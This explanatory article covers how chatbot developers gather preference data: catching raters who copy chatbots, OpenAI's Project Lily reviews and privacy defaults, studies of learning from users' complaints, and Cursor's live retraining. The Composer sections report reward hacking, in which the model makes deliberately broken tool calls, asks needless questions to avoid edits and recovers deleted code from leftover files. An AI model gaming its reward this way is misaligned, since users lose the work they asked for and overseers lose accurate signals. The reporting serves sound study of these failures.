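$$s = \Pr(\text{agree on the same question} \mid Z) - \Pr(\text{agree across different questions} \mid Z)$$

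averaged over the groups. The second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the question.

For example, suppose that among the questions on which the model prefers answer A, careful people choose A 90% of the time on half and 10% of the time on the other half. Two careful raters then agree on 82% of these questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but their labels on two unrelated questions match only 50% of the time, so each scores $0.82 - 0.50 = 0.32$. A rater who copies the model always answers A in this group. These answers match a careful rater's labels half the time, whether or not the question is the same, so the copier scores zero. Someone who clicks at random also scores zero.

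In practice, a cheat's chatbot won't give exactly the same labels as the developer's, so the method needs an assumption. Let $X_i$ and $X_j$ be the honest labels of two raters, and $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ the labels they would get from chatbots. Then

$$I(X_i; X_j \mid Z) > \max\big\{\, I(Z_i; Z_j \mid Z),\ I(Z_i; X_j \mid Z) \,\big\}$$

where $I$ measures how strongly two labels are related once $Z$ is known. Two careful people must still have more in common than two chatbots do, or than a chatbot and a person. If so, and if the developer knows which pairs of labels count as agreement, honest work earns the highest expected score.

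That guarantee covers only raters who, on each question, either report their own judgment or ignore it completely. It doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then combines it with a chatbot's answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues regard such strategies as complex and impractical, but it seems quite ordinary for a rater torn between two answers to ask a chatbot for a second opinion.

They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by four people recruited through Prolific. The assumption generally held when the developer and the cheats used the same model, but it could fail when they used different ones. Simple agreement would have been a poor test because, before the adjustment for $Z$, GPT-4's labels were more strongly related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

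The researchers then replaced some raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. When comparing a genuine rater with a cheat, the method scored the genuine rater higher 85% of the time, against 70% for the best existing method. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, its rate was 77% or lower, while the existing methods' rates were below 50%. When few raters used AI, though, the existing methods often did as well or better.

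The developer in this test had a considerable advantage because it had the same model as the cheats. All the models are also old, and a newer one that predicts people's choices better would leave less human agreement for the method to detect. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheat, so a low score is weak grounds for dismissing anyone.

The method also carries a risk when preferences are changing, because it assumes that raters are interchangeable and rewards them for agreeing. If a developer recruits people from a new group of users with different tastes, they will agree less with the existing raters and may look like cheats. Filtering them out would remove the change that the new data was meant to capture.

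### Project Lily

OpenAI's Project Lily shows what a current rating job involves. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September 2026 investigation for the news site 404 Media, used leaked documents and real prompts to describe how hundreds of contractors assess ChatGPT's answers to real users. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, the task has these steps:

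1. The reviewer reads a real conversation, after software has tried to remove personal details. A summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT accompanies it and sometimes includes the user's location.
2. The reviewer writes a summary of what the user was trying to accomplish.
3. The reviewer critiques several versions of ChatGPT's response.
4. The reviewer rates each version from one to seven.

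The ratings are supposed to make ChatGPT less flattering and more restrained, with fewer emojis, and to keep it from claiming human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, it can say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy.

The recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds some of the reviewers, and Mercor handles their pay. One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, but called the work repetitive and complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict one another.

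In this dataset, users supply the prompts ($\rho_t$), ChatGPT supplies the answers ($\pi_t$), and contractors, rather than the users who asked, judge which answer is better ($P_t$). Using real prompts therefore keeps the requests current, but the dataset doesn't record which answers current users prefer.

### New instructions, different labels

Suppose a reviewer gives a cheerful answer with emojis a 6 and a plainer answer a 5. The guidelines then change to deduct two points for emojis. When the same reviewer rates both answers again, the first gets a 4 and the plainer one ranks higher. In the stored ratings this looks like preference drift, although neither the user nor the reviewer has changed their mind.

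The developer may have intended the change. A company that wants less flattery, as OpenAI does after its over-agreeable GPT-4o, can't just reproduce what users reward, so it has to tell raters to apply a different standard. The resulting labels are then evidence of how well the answers meet that standard, and only indirectly of what users like.

The age of these labels is a poor guide to which ones to trust. A method such as NS-DPO, which gives older ratings less weight, would give nearly full weight to a rating from the week before the emoji rule, even though the rule made it obsolete. It would also discount a year-old rating of two answers without emojis, which the rule doesn't affect. A developer who records which version of the guidelines applied to each rating can instead discount only the ratings that a revision affects. To measure the effect of a revision, the developer can ask the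 same reviewers to rate a fixed set of old conversations under both versions, in random order. Contradictory guidelines are harder to correct for, because two conscientious reviewers may follow different passages.

The people doing the rating change too. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads was hired for and fired from seven rating projects between February and April 2026. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, another rater describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. Later labels from such a project come from different people with less time to think, which gives them another reason to use a chatbot. Without a record of who rated what, and under which conditions, a developer could easily mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in taste.

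### Whose chats reach the raters

OpenAI removes names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers with a model it calls Privacy Filter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI itself warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. Short chats are therefore a particular problem. Even if the model removed every name, the substance of a conversation would remain, and some users whose chats reached reviewers had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversations secret.

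When Cox asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a help page that says humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. Constantin argues that under a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, OpenAI had to inform users when it collected the conversations, even if reviewers couldn't identify them.

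Anthropic confirmed that people review Claude conversations too. It said this applies only to users who have the setting "Help improve our AI models" switched on. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic also said it removes account identifiers, such as email addresses, before the review.

Press reports from September 2026 describe ChatGPT's equivalent setting as on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. The reports differ on Anthropic's setting. International Business Times describes it as opt-in, while Tom's Hardware says such settings are on by default in every chatbot its writer could think of.

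The default matters for the data as well as for privacy, since most people probably never change it. If a share $w_g$ of users belongs to group $g$, and a fraction $a_g$ of that group has the setting on, the group's share of the people available for review is

$$\frac{w_g\,a_g}{\sum_h w_h\,a_h}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in ten is an AI enthusiast. If the setting starts on, and 90% of enthusiasts and 85% of everyone else leave it on, enthusiasts make up 11% of the pool, close to their true share. If it starts off, and 40% of enthusiasts and 2% of everyone else turn it on, enthusiasts make up 69% of the pool. Developers therefore face an uncomfortable trade-off between consent and representativeness. A default of "on" gives a more representative sample, but largely because many people don't know about the setting. A developer who asks for active consent gets a more willing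 but less typical group, and would need to reweight it or pay a representative sample of users to take part.

Because business accounts are excluded, work requests drop out of the pool when employers give their staff company accounts, as in the ChatGPT usage records. A model tuned on the remaining prompts may therefore suit personal conversations better than office tasks.

According to International Business Times, ChatGPT's opt-out setting isn't retroactive, so conversations from before a user opted out remain eligible for review. People who have opted out can therefore still be represented, but only by their older requests. If news of Project Lily leads many users to opt out, the newest prompts will come from a different mix of people than the older ones, even if ChatGPT's users stay the same.

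## Experiments on feedback taken from ordinary conversations

The contractors on Project Lily judge answers on behalf of the people who asked for them. Those people often judge the answers themselves in their next message, when they complain, correct the chatbot or ask again. These reactions can be collected without hired raters, but researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them. Most of the experiments also rely on old conversations with models that few people still use.

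### From a reply to a training example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to pack for three days in Oslo in January. The chatbot lists two shirts, a laptop, an umbrella and a few other things. The user replies that the list is missing a coat, adds that they're only taking hand luggage, and asks what time it is in Oslo.

The developer first has to recognise that this message contains a reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat conversations that went beyond one exchange:

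| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New or substantially changed request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

In the first study, 45% of the messages after the first request were reactions to an earlier answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted 92% of the follow-up messages as feedback. Their small sample may explain some of the gap, but the two studies also define feedback differently. A substantially reworded request counts as a new request in the first study and as a complaint in the second.

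Human annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

The next step is to decide what the reaction shows about the previous answer. The user might be rewording the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, or asking for something the answer left out. In the Oslo example, the remark about the coat corrects a mistake, but the question about the time is unrelated to the packing list.

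The developer can then turn the reaction into training data in three ways. The simplest is to label the whole list as bad. A method called KTO can train on single answers marked good or bad, without needing pairs. But a label doesn't record the reason, so training discourages including the shirts as much as leaving out the coat.

The developer can also use the user's reaction to produce a corrected answer. A language model rewrites the list based on that reaction, and the developer either trains the chatbot to imitate the new list or stores it as the preferred answer in a comparison with the old one. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to code completion, using the code a programmer finally keeps as the corrected answer.

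The developer can also compute a reward, even a separate one for each word. Suppose the chatbot had a 20% chance of writing "umbrella" at that point in the list, but only a 5% chance after reading the complaint, because "coat" is now a likely alternative. The reward for "umbrella" is then $\ln(0.05/0.20) = -1.4$. If the chance of "laptop" hasn't changed, its reward is zero.

### Whose reactions end up in the log

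WildChat conversations average 2.54 exchanges, so about 39% of answers are the last in their conversation and get no reaction. Some users leave because they have what they needed and others because they have given up, but the log looks the same in both cases.

The reactions users do give are a poor guide to how good the answers were. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users complain about 30% of bad answers but praise only 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the developer collects 60 complaints and 16 messages of praise, so 79% of reactions are negative even though only 20% of answers were bad. If one group of users complains more readily than another, its tastes will also influence the next model more.

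The balance between praise and complaints depends heavily on how researchers define them. In the ChatGPT records described earlier, Chatterji and colleagues found that satisfied reactions were at least three times as common as dissatisfied ones. In WildChat, attempts with feedback outnumber praise by 21 to 1. The two studies differ in their categories as well as in their users and models. In the WildChat analysis, a request for more detail counts as another attempt, though the user may have been happy with the first answer.

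Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, both in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people try out and compare language models. When they read some of the praised examples, they found users thanking the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS data, many came from people trying to get past the model's safety rules. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce its compliance with such requests. Complaints seldom followed refusals, which made up less than 3% of answers in every group the researchers examined.

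Users can also report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose a chatbot writes a database command to delete inactive accounts but leaves out the inactivity condition, so the command deletes every account. A user who can't read the code may thank it, and the log then contains praise for a disastrous answer. Other users will "correct" an answer that was right. Detecting users' reactions more accurately doesn't fix these errors, because the users' judgment is wrong.

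### Do complaints improve the answers?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that someone complained. They took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once from the request, the original answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two new answers. In the LMSYS data, the answer informed by the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the reward model's input included the complaint, and 19% when it included just the original request.

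The packing list suggests one reason for the second figure. A list limited to hand luggage is better for this user, but to a judge who sees only the original request, it seems to leave things out for no reason.

The researchers then trained two open 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per setting. They tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and more complex. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the two benchmarks use different scales. The results with WildChat data were:

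| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

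The complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. On WildBench, the models did best when they simply imitated GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed requests already state most of what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

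Unreliable feedback detection may have contributed. If many of the supposed complaints were really new requests, GPT-4o-mini would have been trying to fit unrelated material into its answers, for example by adding the time in Oslo to a packing list.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and the automatic judges are at fault. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming and mathematics, and had a language model make four faulty versions of each. Each version had a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. The same model then wrote a short complaint about each of the 2,000 faulty answers, in the style of a hurried user.

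Two models then revised every faulty answer, both with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chat collections.

| Faulty answers | Revised by | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge chose the fixed answer when only the complaint led to a fix |
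|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(The paper's text gives 43% and 78% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, while its tables give the figures above.)

Complaints led to more fixes, but the judge often preferred an answer that still contained the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models have trouble recognising the same errors they have trouble fixing. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions in cases where Qwen had fixed the error only when shown the complaint. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, but 72% when it had also needed the complaint. Seeing the complaint also shifted the revisions towards substance rather than style,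 whereas the judge tended to reward stylistic polish.

The test with planted errors is more convincing than the one with real complaints. Human checkers agreed closely with the automatic judgments of whether a planted error had been removed (a kappa of 0.81), but only weakly with the judgments in the real cases (0.24). Another weakness of the test with real complaints is that it judged revisions by whether they addressed the complaint. This favors revisions written with the complaint in view, even if the user was wrong.

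However, the simulated users always knew what was wrong, and in the main test they also explained how to fix it. When they said only that the answer was wrong, the gain fell from 9 points to 3 for Gemini and from 32 to 10 for Qwen. When the planted error swapped cause and effect, Gemini fixed fewer answers after such a complaint (80%) than with no complaint (85%).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't overturned the earlier training results. A biased judge could explain why complaints lowered the WildBench scores, but only if the bias mattered much more on harder questions, because complaints raised the scores on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scored with the same instructions. That is plausible, but neither study tested it.

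The two studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of real complaints that seemed to apply to anyone asking the same question. They dropped cases like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way. Both could be right if about half of complaints can improve a model for everyone and the rest mostly help the person who made them.

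### Rewriting answers for a particular user

Jin and colleagues try to keep personal complaints useful by giving the model a description of the user who made them. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, called a *persona*. The model then uses the complaint to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original for a user with that persona.

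In their second method, which doesn't need a complaint, the model writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model is given the persona and scores the answers, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as each user might. Before training, the model won 32.5% of comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by users' complaints, and 51.3% after training with persona-based scores instead.

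A model trained on rewrites made without the complaints reached 46.3%, so about 70% of this gain came from rewriting alone. The researchers also used the reward model to discard poor rewrites. Without this filtering, the improvement on their user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama 73–74% of the time, but they didn't compare these models with the one trained without complaints.

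Another weakness of the data is that a user's complaint may not fit the answer it is paired with. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. For example, the complaint "you forgot a coat" gives Llama nothing to correct if its packing list already includes one.

Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. In a separate test on mathematics, the complaints came from simulated users, who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it, though real students would often miss that step. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

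### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rewrite nor a reward model. Their method computes a reward for each word, as in the umbrella example. The model reads the conversation $x$ and its answer $y$ twice, once with the user's next message $o$ and once without it. Each word or part of a word, $y_i$, then receives the reward

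$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. Training makes words with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. If the user asks for a more direct answer, for example, the filler words get negative rewards.

The prompt tells the model to use the user's later message as guidance for its answer. This instruction is essential because a complaint about a missing coat is also evidence that the answer didn't mention one. A model that only tried to infer which answer came before the complaint would be more likely to leave out the coat.

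The method needs no separate step to detect feedback, because an unrelated message barely changes the probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then asked a multiplication question, the rewards were close to zero throughout.

The researchers trained on about 50,000 real user reactions from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatically judged test of open-ended answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval.

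These improvements are modest, but they didn't come from copying the logged answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9%.

In another experiment, the model kept learning as it talked to a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the simulated user's judge preferred the updated model to the original more than 85% of the time. In a separate run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed its behaviour. This run tested true preference drift, which the CPPO and COPR experiments didn't include. But the same language model played the user and judged the results, and it reacted to answers far more consistently than most people would.

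### Separating corrections from personal wishes

A model used by everyone shouldn't adopt every user's wishes as its default. Jin and colleagues found that, of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% favoured full answers and 36% favoured concise ones.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore split each reaction into parts and treat them differently. In the Oslo example, the coat is what they call a *Fix*. Any good packing list for January includes one, so the model should learn to include it by default. Hand luggage is a *Spec*, a wish that is compatible with the request but that other users may not share. The question about the time is a *Null*, from which the model should learn nothing about packing lists.

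Their method, SLIFT, adds two small trainable components to a frozen language model. The first learns the Fixes by the hindsight method, with a penalty for changing its other behaviour. The second learns from the Specs. It reads a new request and the first component's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change for the first component to make.

Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of users' reactions to answers in real conversations as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. By this count, only about a fifth of this feedback justifies changing the model's default behaviour.

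The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model on 15,000 real reactions. Its IFEval score rose from 65.9% to 69.7% and its AlpacaEval score from 63.8% to 66.4%. When the first component learned both Fixes and Specs, the scores were about two points lower, so separating the two seems to help. But on new requests from the same source as the training data, the model's win rate over the logged answers rose by only about one point.

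Li and colleagues also compared how often simulated and real users gave fully usable feedback, meaning feedback that was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97% of tasks and real users in 50%. The gap hardly narrowed after the researchers matched the types of task. A method that works with simulated users will therefore probably learn more slowly from real ones.

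### One pass over an old log

The training experiments differ in whether the researchers went on to collect reactions to the updated model:

| Experiment | Who reacted | Whose answers they reacted to | New reactions after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Real users | Older models, mainly Vicuna and GPT | No |
| Jin and colleagues, general requests | Real users | ChatGPT | No |
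| Jin and colleagues, mathematics | Simulated users | Stored faulty solutions | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general training | Real users | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal preferences | Simulated users | The model in training | Yes, continually |
| Li and colleagues, real conversations | Real users | GPT models | No |
| Li and colleagues, simulated conversations | Simulated users | The model in training | Yes, once |

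None of the experiments with real users collected new reactions after a model update. Some of Jin and colleagues' training was "online", but only in the sense that the model wrote new answers for a reward model to score. They expect large further gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they haven't tested this.

A second round of training did help when the users were simulated. Li and colleagues trained on half of the tasks, used the updated model to collect reactions on the other half, and trained again. All the methods they compared improved further, and SLIFT's lead grew. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh reactions, because the second round also added data.

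Their analysis does explain why old logs become less useful as the model changes. If $g_{\text{log}}$ is the training update computed from the old answers and $g_{\text{now}}$ is the update that the current model's own answers would give, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{log}} - g_{\text{now}} \rVert \le 2G\,D_{\text{TV}}$$

where $G$ limits how strongly any one piece of text can affect the update. $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the old partial answers differ from those the current model writes, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). When the current model writes much as the old one did, the log gives nearly the right update. As the two diverge, the guarantee weakens, and at $D_{\text{TV}} = 1$ the old log could even push the model in the opposite direction from its own users' reactions.

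Learning continually from new reactions would carry its own risk, because a few users who deliberately gave false feedback could alter a model that everyone uses. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish hostile from honest feedback.

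## Live products that retrain on their users' reactions

Some companies train models on reactions from people using their current products. Several times a day, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, releases a new version of a model, collects users' reactions to it and trains the next version on them. Meta and OpenAI have also trained chatbots on users' heart and thumb reactions. The companies reported all the results for these systems themselves, and outsiders don't have the data to check them.

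### Cursor Tab: a reaction within seconds

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Shomil Jain, 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

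Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to know when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter in 2022. It computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

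$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, with a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$, so an equal reward and penalty would set it at 50%.

The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. The simple version would have favoured trivial suggestions. A one-word completion that users accept 90% of the time would get an average reward of 0.65, while a ten-line suggestion that they accept 40% of the time would get only 0.15, even though it might save much more work.

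Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method, which estimates how to change the model's settings $\theta$ to raise its average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is a suggestion or the choice to show nothing, and $R$ is the reward. Each step shifts the model towards actions with higher rewards. The estimate is correct only if the suggestions come from the model being updated, so every update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Cursor deals with this by releasing the updated model to users and collecting their reactions before the next step. In 2025, the release and collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours.

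The formula treats $P$, the mix of situations users are in, as fixed. In practice, an accepted suggestion changes the code and perhaps how the programmer works afterwards. Because the formula leaves out these later effects, training doesn't reward Tab for making programmers more predictable, though they could still drift towards what it suggests.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$) and had fewer to dismiss. With an old acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. A stricter filter alone would probably have done worse, since filters usually remove some suggestions that people would have accepted. However, Jain doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models, and the acceptance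 rate isn't an independent test of quality because it is close to what the reward measures.

Jain reports no failures, but the method can miss changes in what users want, because people can't react to suggestions they never see. If Tab has learned to show nothing in a situation where users would now welcome help, Cursor finds out only if the model still makes an occasional trial suggestion there.

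### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A user describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code across the project. Its main training takes place in simulated sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as copies of the editor's working environment, with rewards for code that is correct, concise and well constructed. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore adds training on real use, described in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

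1. Cursor gives users the current version and converts their interactions with it into rewards, using billions of tokens (words or parts of words).
2. It adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that earned higher rewards.
3. It runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the reactions are to the version being trained. The reactions are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation.

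Jackson and colleagues evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. They don't report starting rates or margins of error. If 20% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before and the 3.13% drop is relative, the new share would be 19.4%.

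Cursor uses similar measures to test changes to the software around its models. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define a "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed code that remains after fixed periods. They also have a language model read users' replies, treating a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error message as a bad one.

How long code survives is hard to measure because the result can depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines in 215 open-source projects to compare code from AI agents with code from people. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 analyses found that the agent's lines were modified sooner than people's when every line was treated as independent. Only three of the 22 did after allowing for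 lines in the same project changing together. For closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method affected the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

An A/B test avoids some of these problems, because it applies the same measure to both versions. But one user can delete hundreds of lines at once, so an analysis that counted each edit separately would overstate how certain a 2% improvement is. Code can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely.

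### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Live training also gave Composer opportunities for *reward hacking*, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

In the first case, Composer made deliberately broken tool calls. A tool call is an instruction to the editor, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with broken calls as negative.

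In the second case, Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized it for asking too many questions. Without intervention, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't give the new formula.

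The same behaviour could raise the share of edits that users keep without improving any edit. Suppose Composer handles 100 requests. Half need easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and half need risky ones, of which they keep 60%, so users keep 75% overall. If Composer replaces half of the risky edits with questions, the share rises to 80%, but 25 users receive a question instead of the work they asked for. A developer therefore needs to track how many edits the model makes as well as the share that users keep.

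Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which was sensible because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for something, so Composer's reward has to penalize doing nothing.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

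In both examples, the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users who got a failed command or an unnecessary question could presumably see that something was wrong, but their annoyance didn't stop training from reinforcing the behaviour. Cursor discovered the problem with the questions by monitoring the editing rate.

Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of an outside library. Cursor found these problems with AI monitoring tools, without involving users.

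Even a reward that recorded every complaint would miss faults that users don't notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A bug might have two possible fixes. Users would initially keep a quick patch 95% of the time, but it would fail within a month in 30% of cases. They would keep a more thorough repair 90% of the time, because it changes more files, but it would fail within a month in only 5% of cases. A reward based on the first few hours would favour the patch, and with more users and faster updates the model would only learn to prefer it sooner.

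Some outside evidence suggests that faults that take time to appear matter in this product. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Adopters wrote code faster for two months, and then the gain disappeared. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

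Much of this came from having more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and increased complexity by about 9%. In the study, problems built up over months, far outside the period in which Composer collects most of its feedback. The study doesn't show that training on users' reactions damages code, because most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, before Cursor described either form of live training, and their programmers could choose models from several companies.

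Collecting users' judgments later would help, but it would make the data less fresh. With a new version every five hours, a user's judgment after 30 days could be about a model that Cursor has since replaced up to 144 times. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, so that users give feedback less often but on a finished result. That would make each reaction more informative and probably slow the retraining cycle.

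### Cursor's test suite

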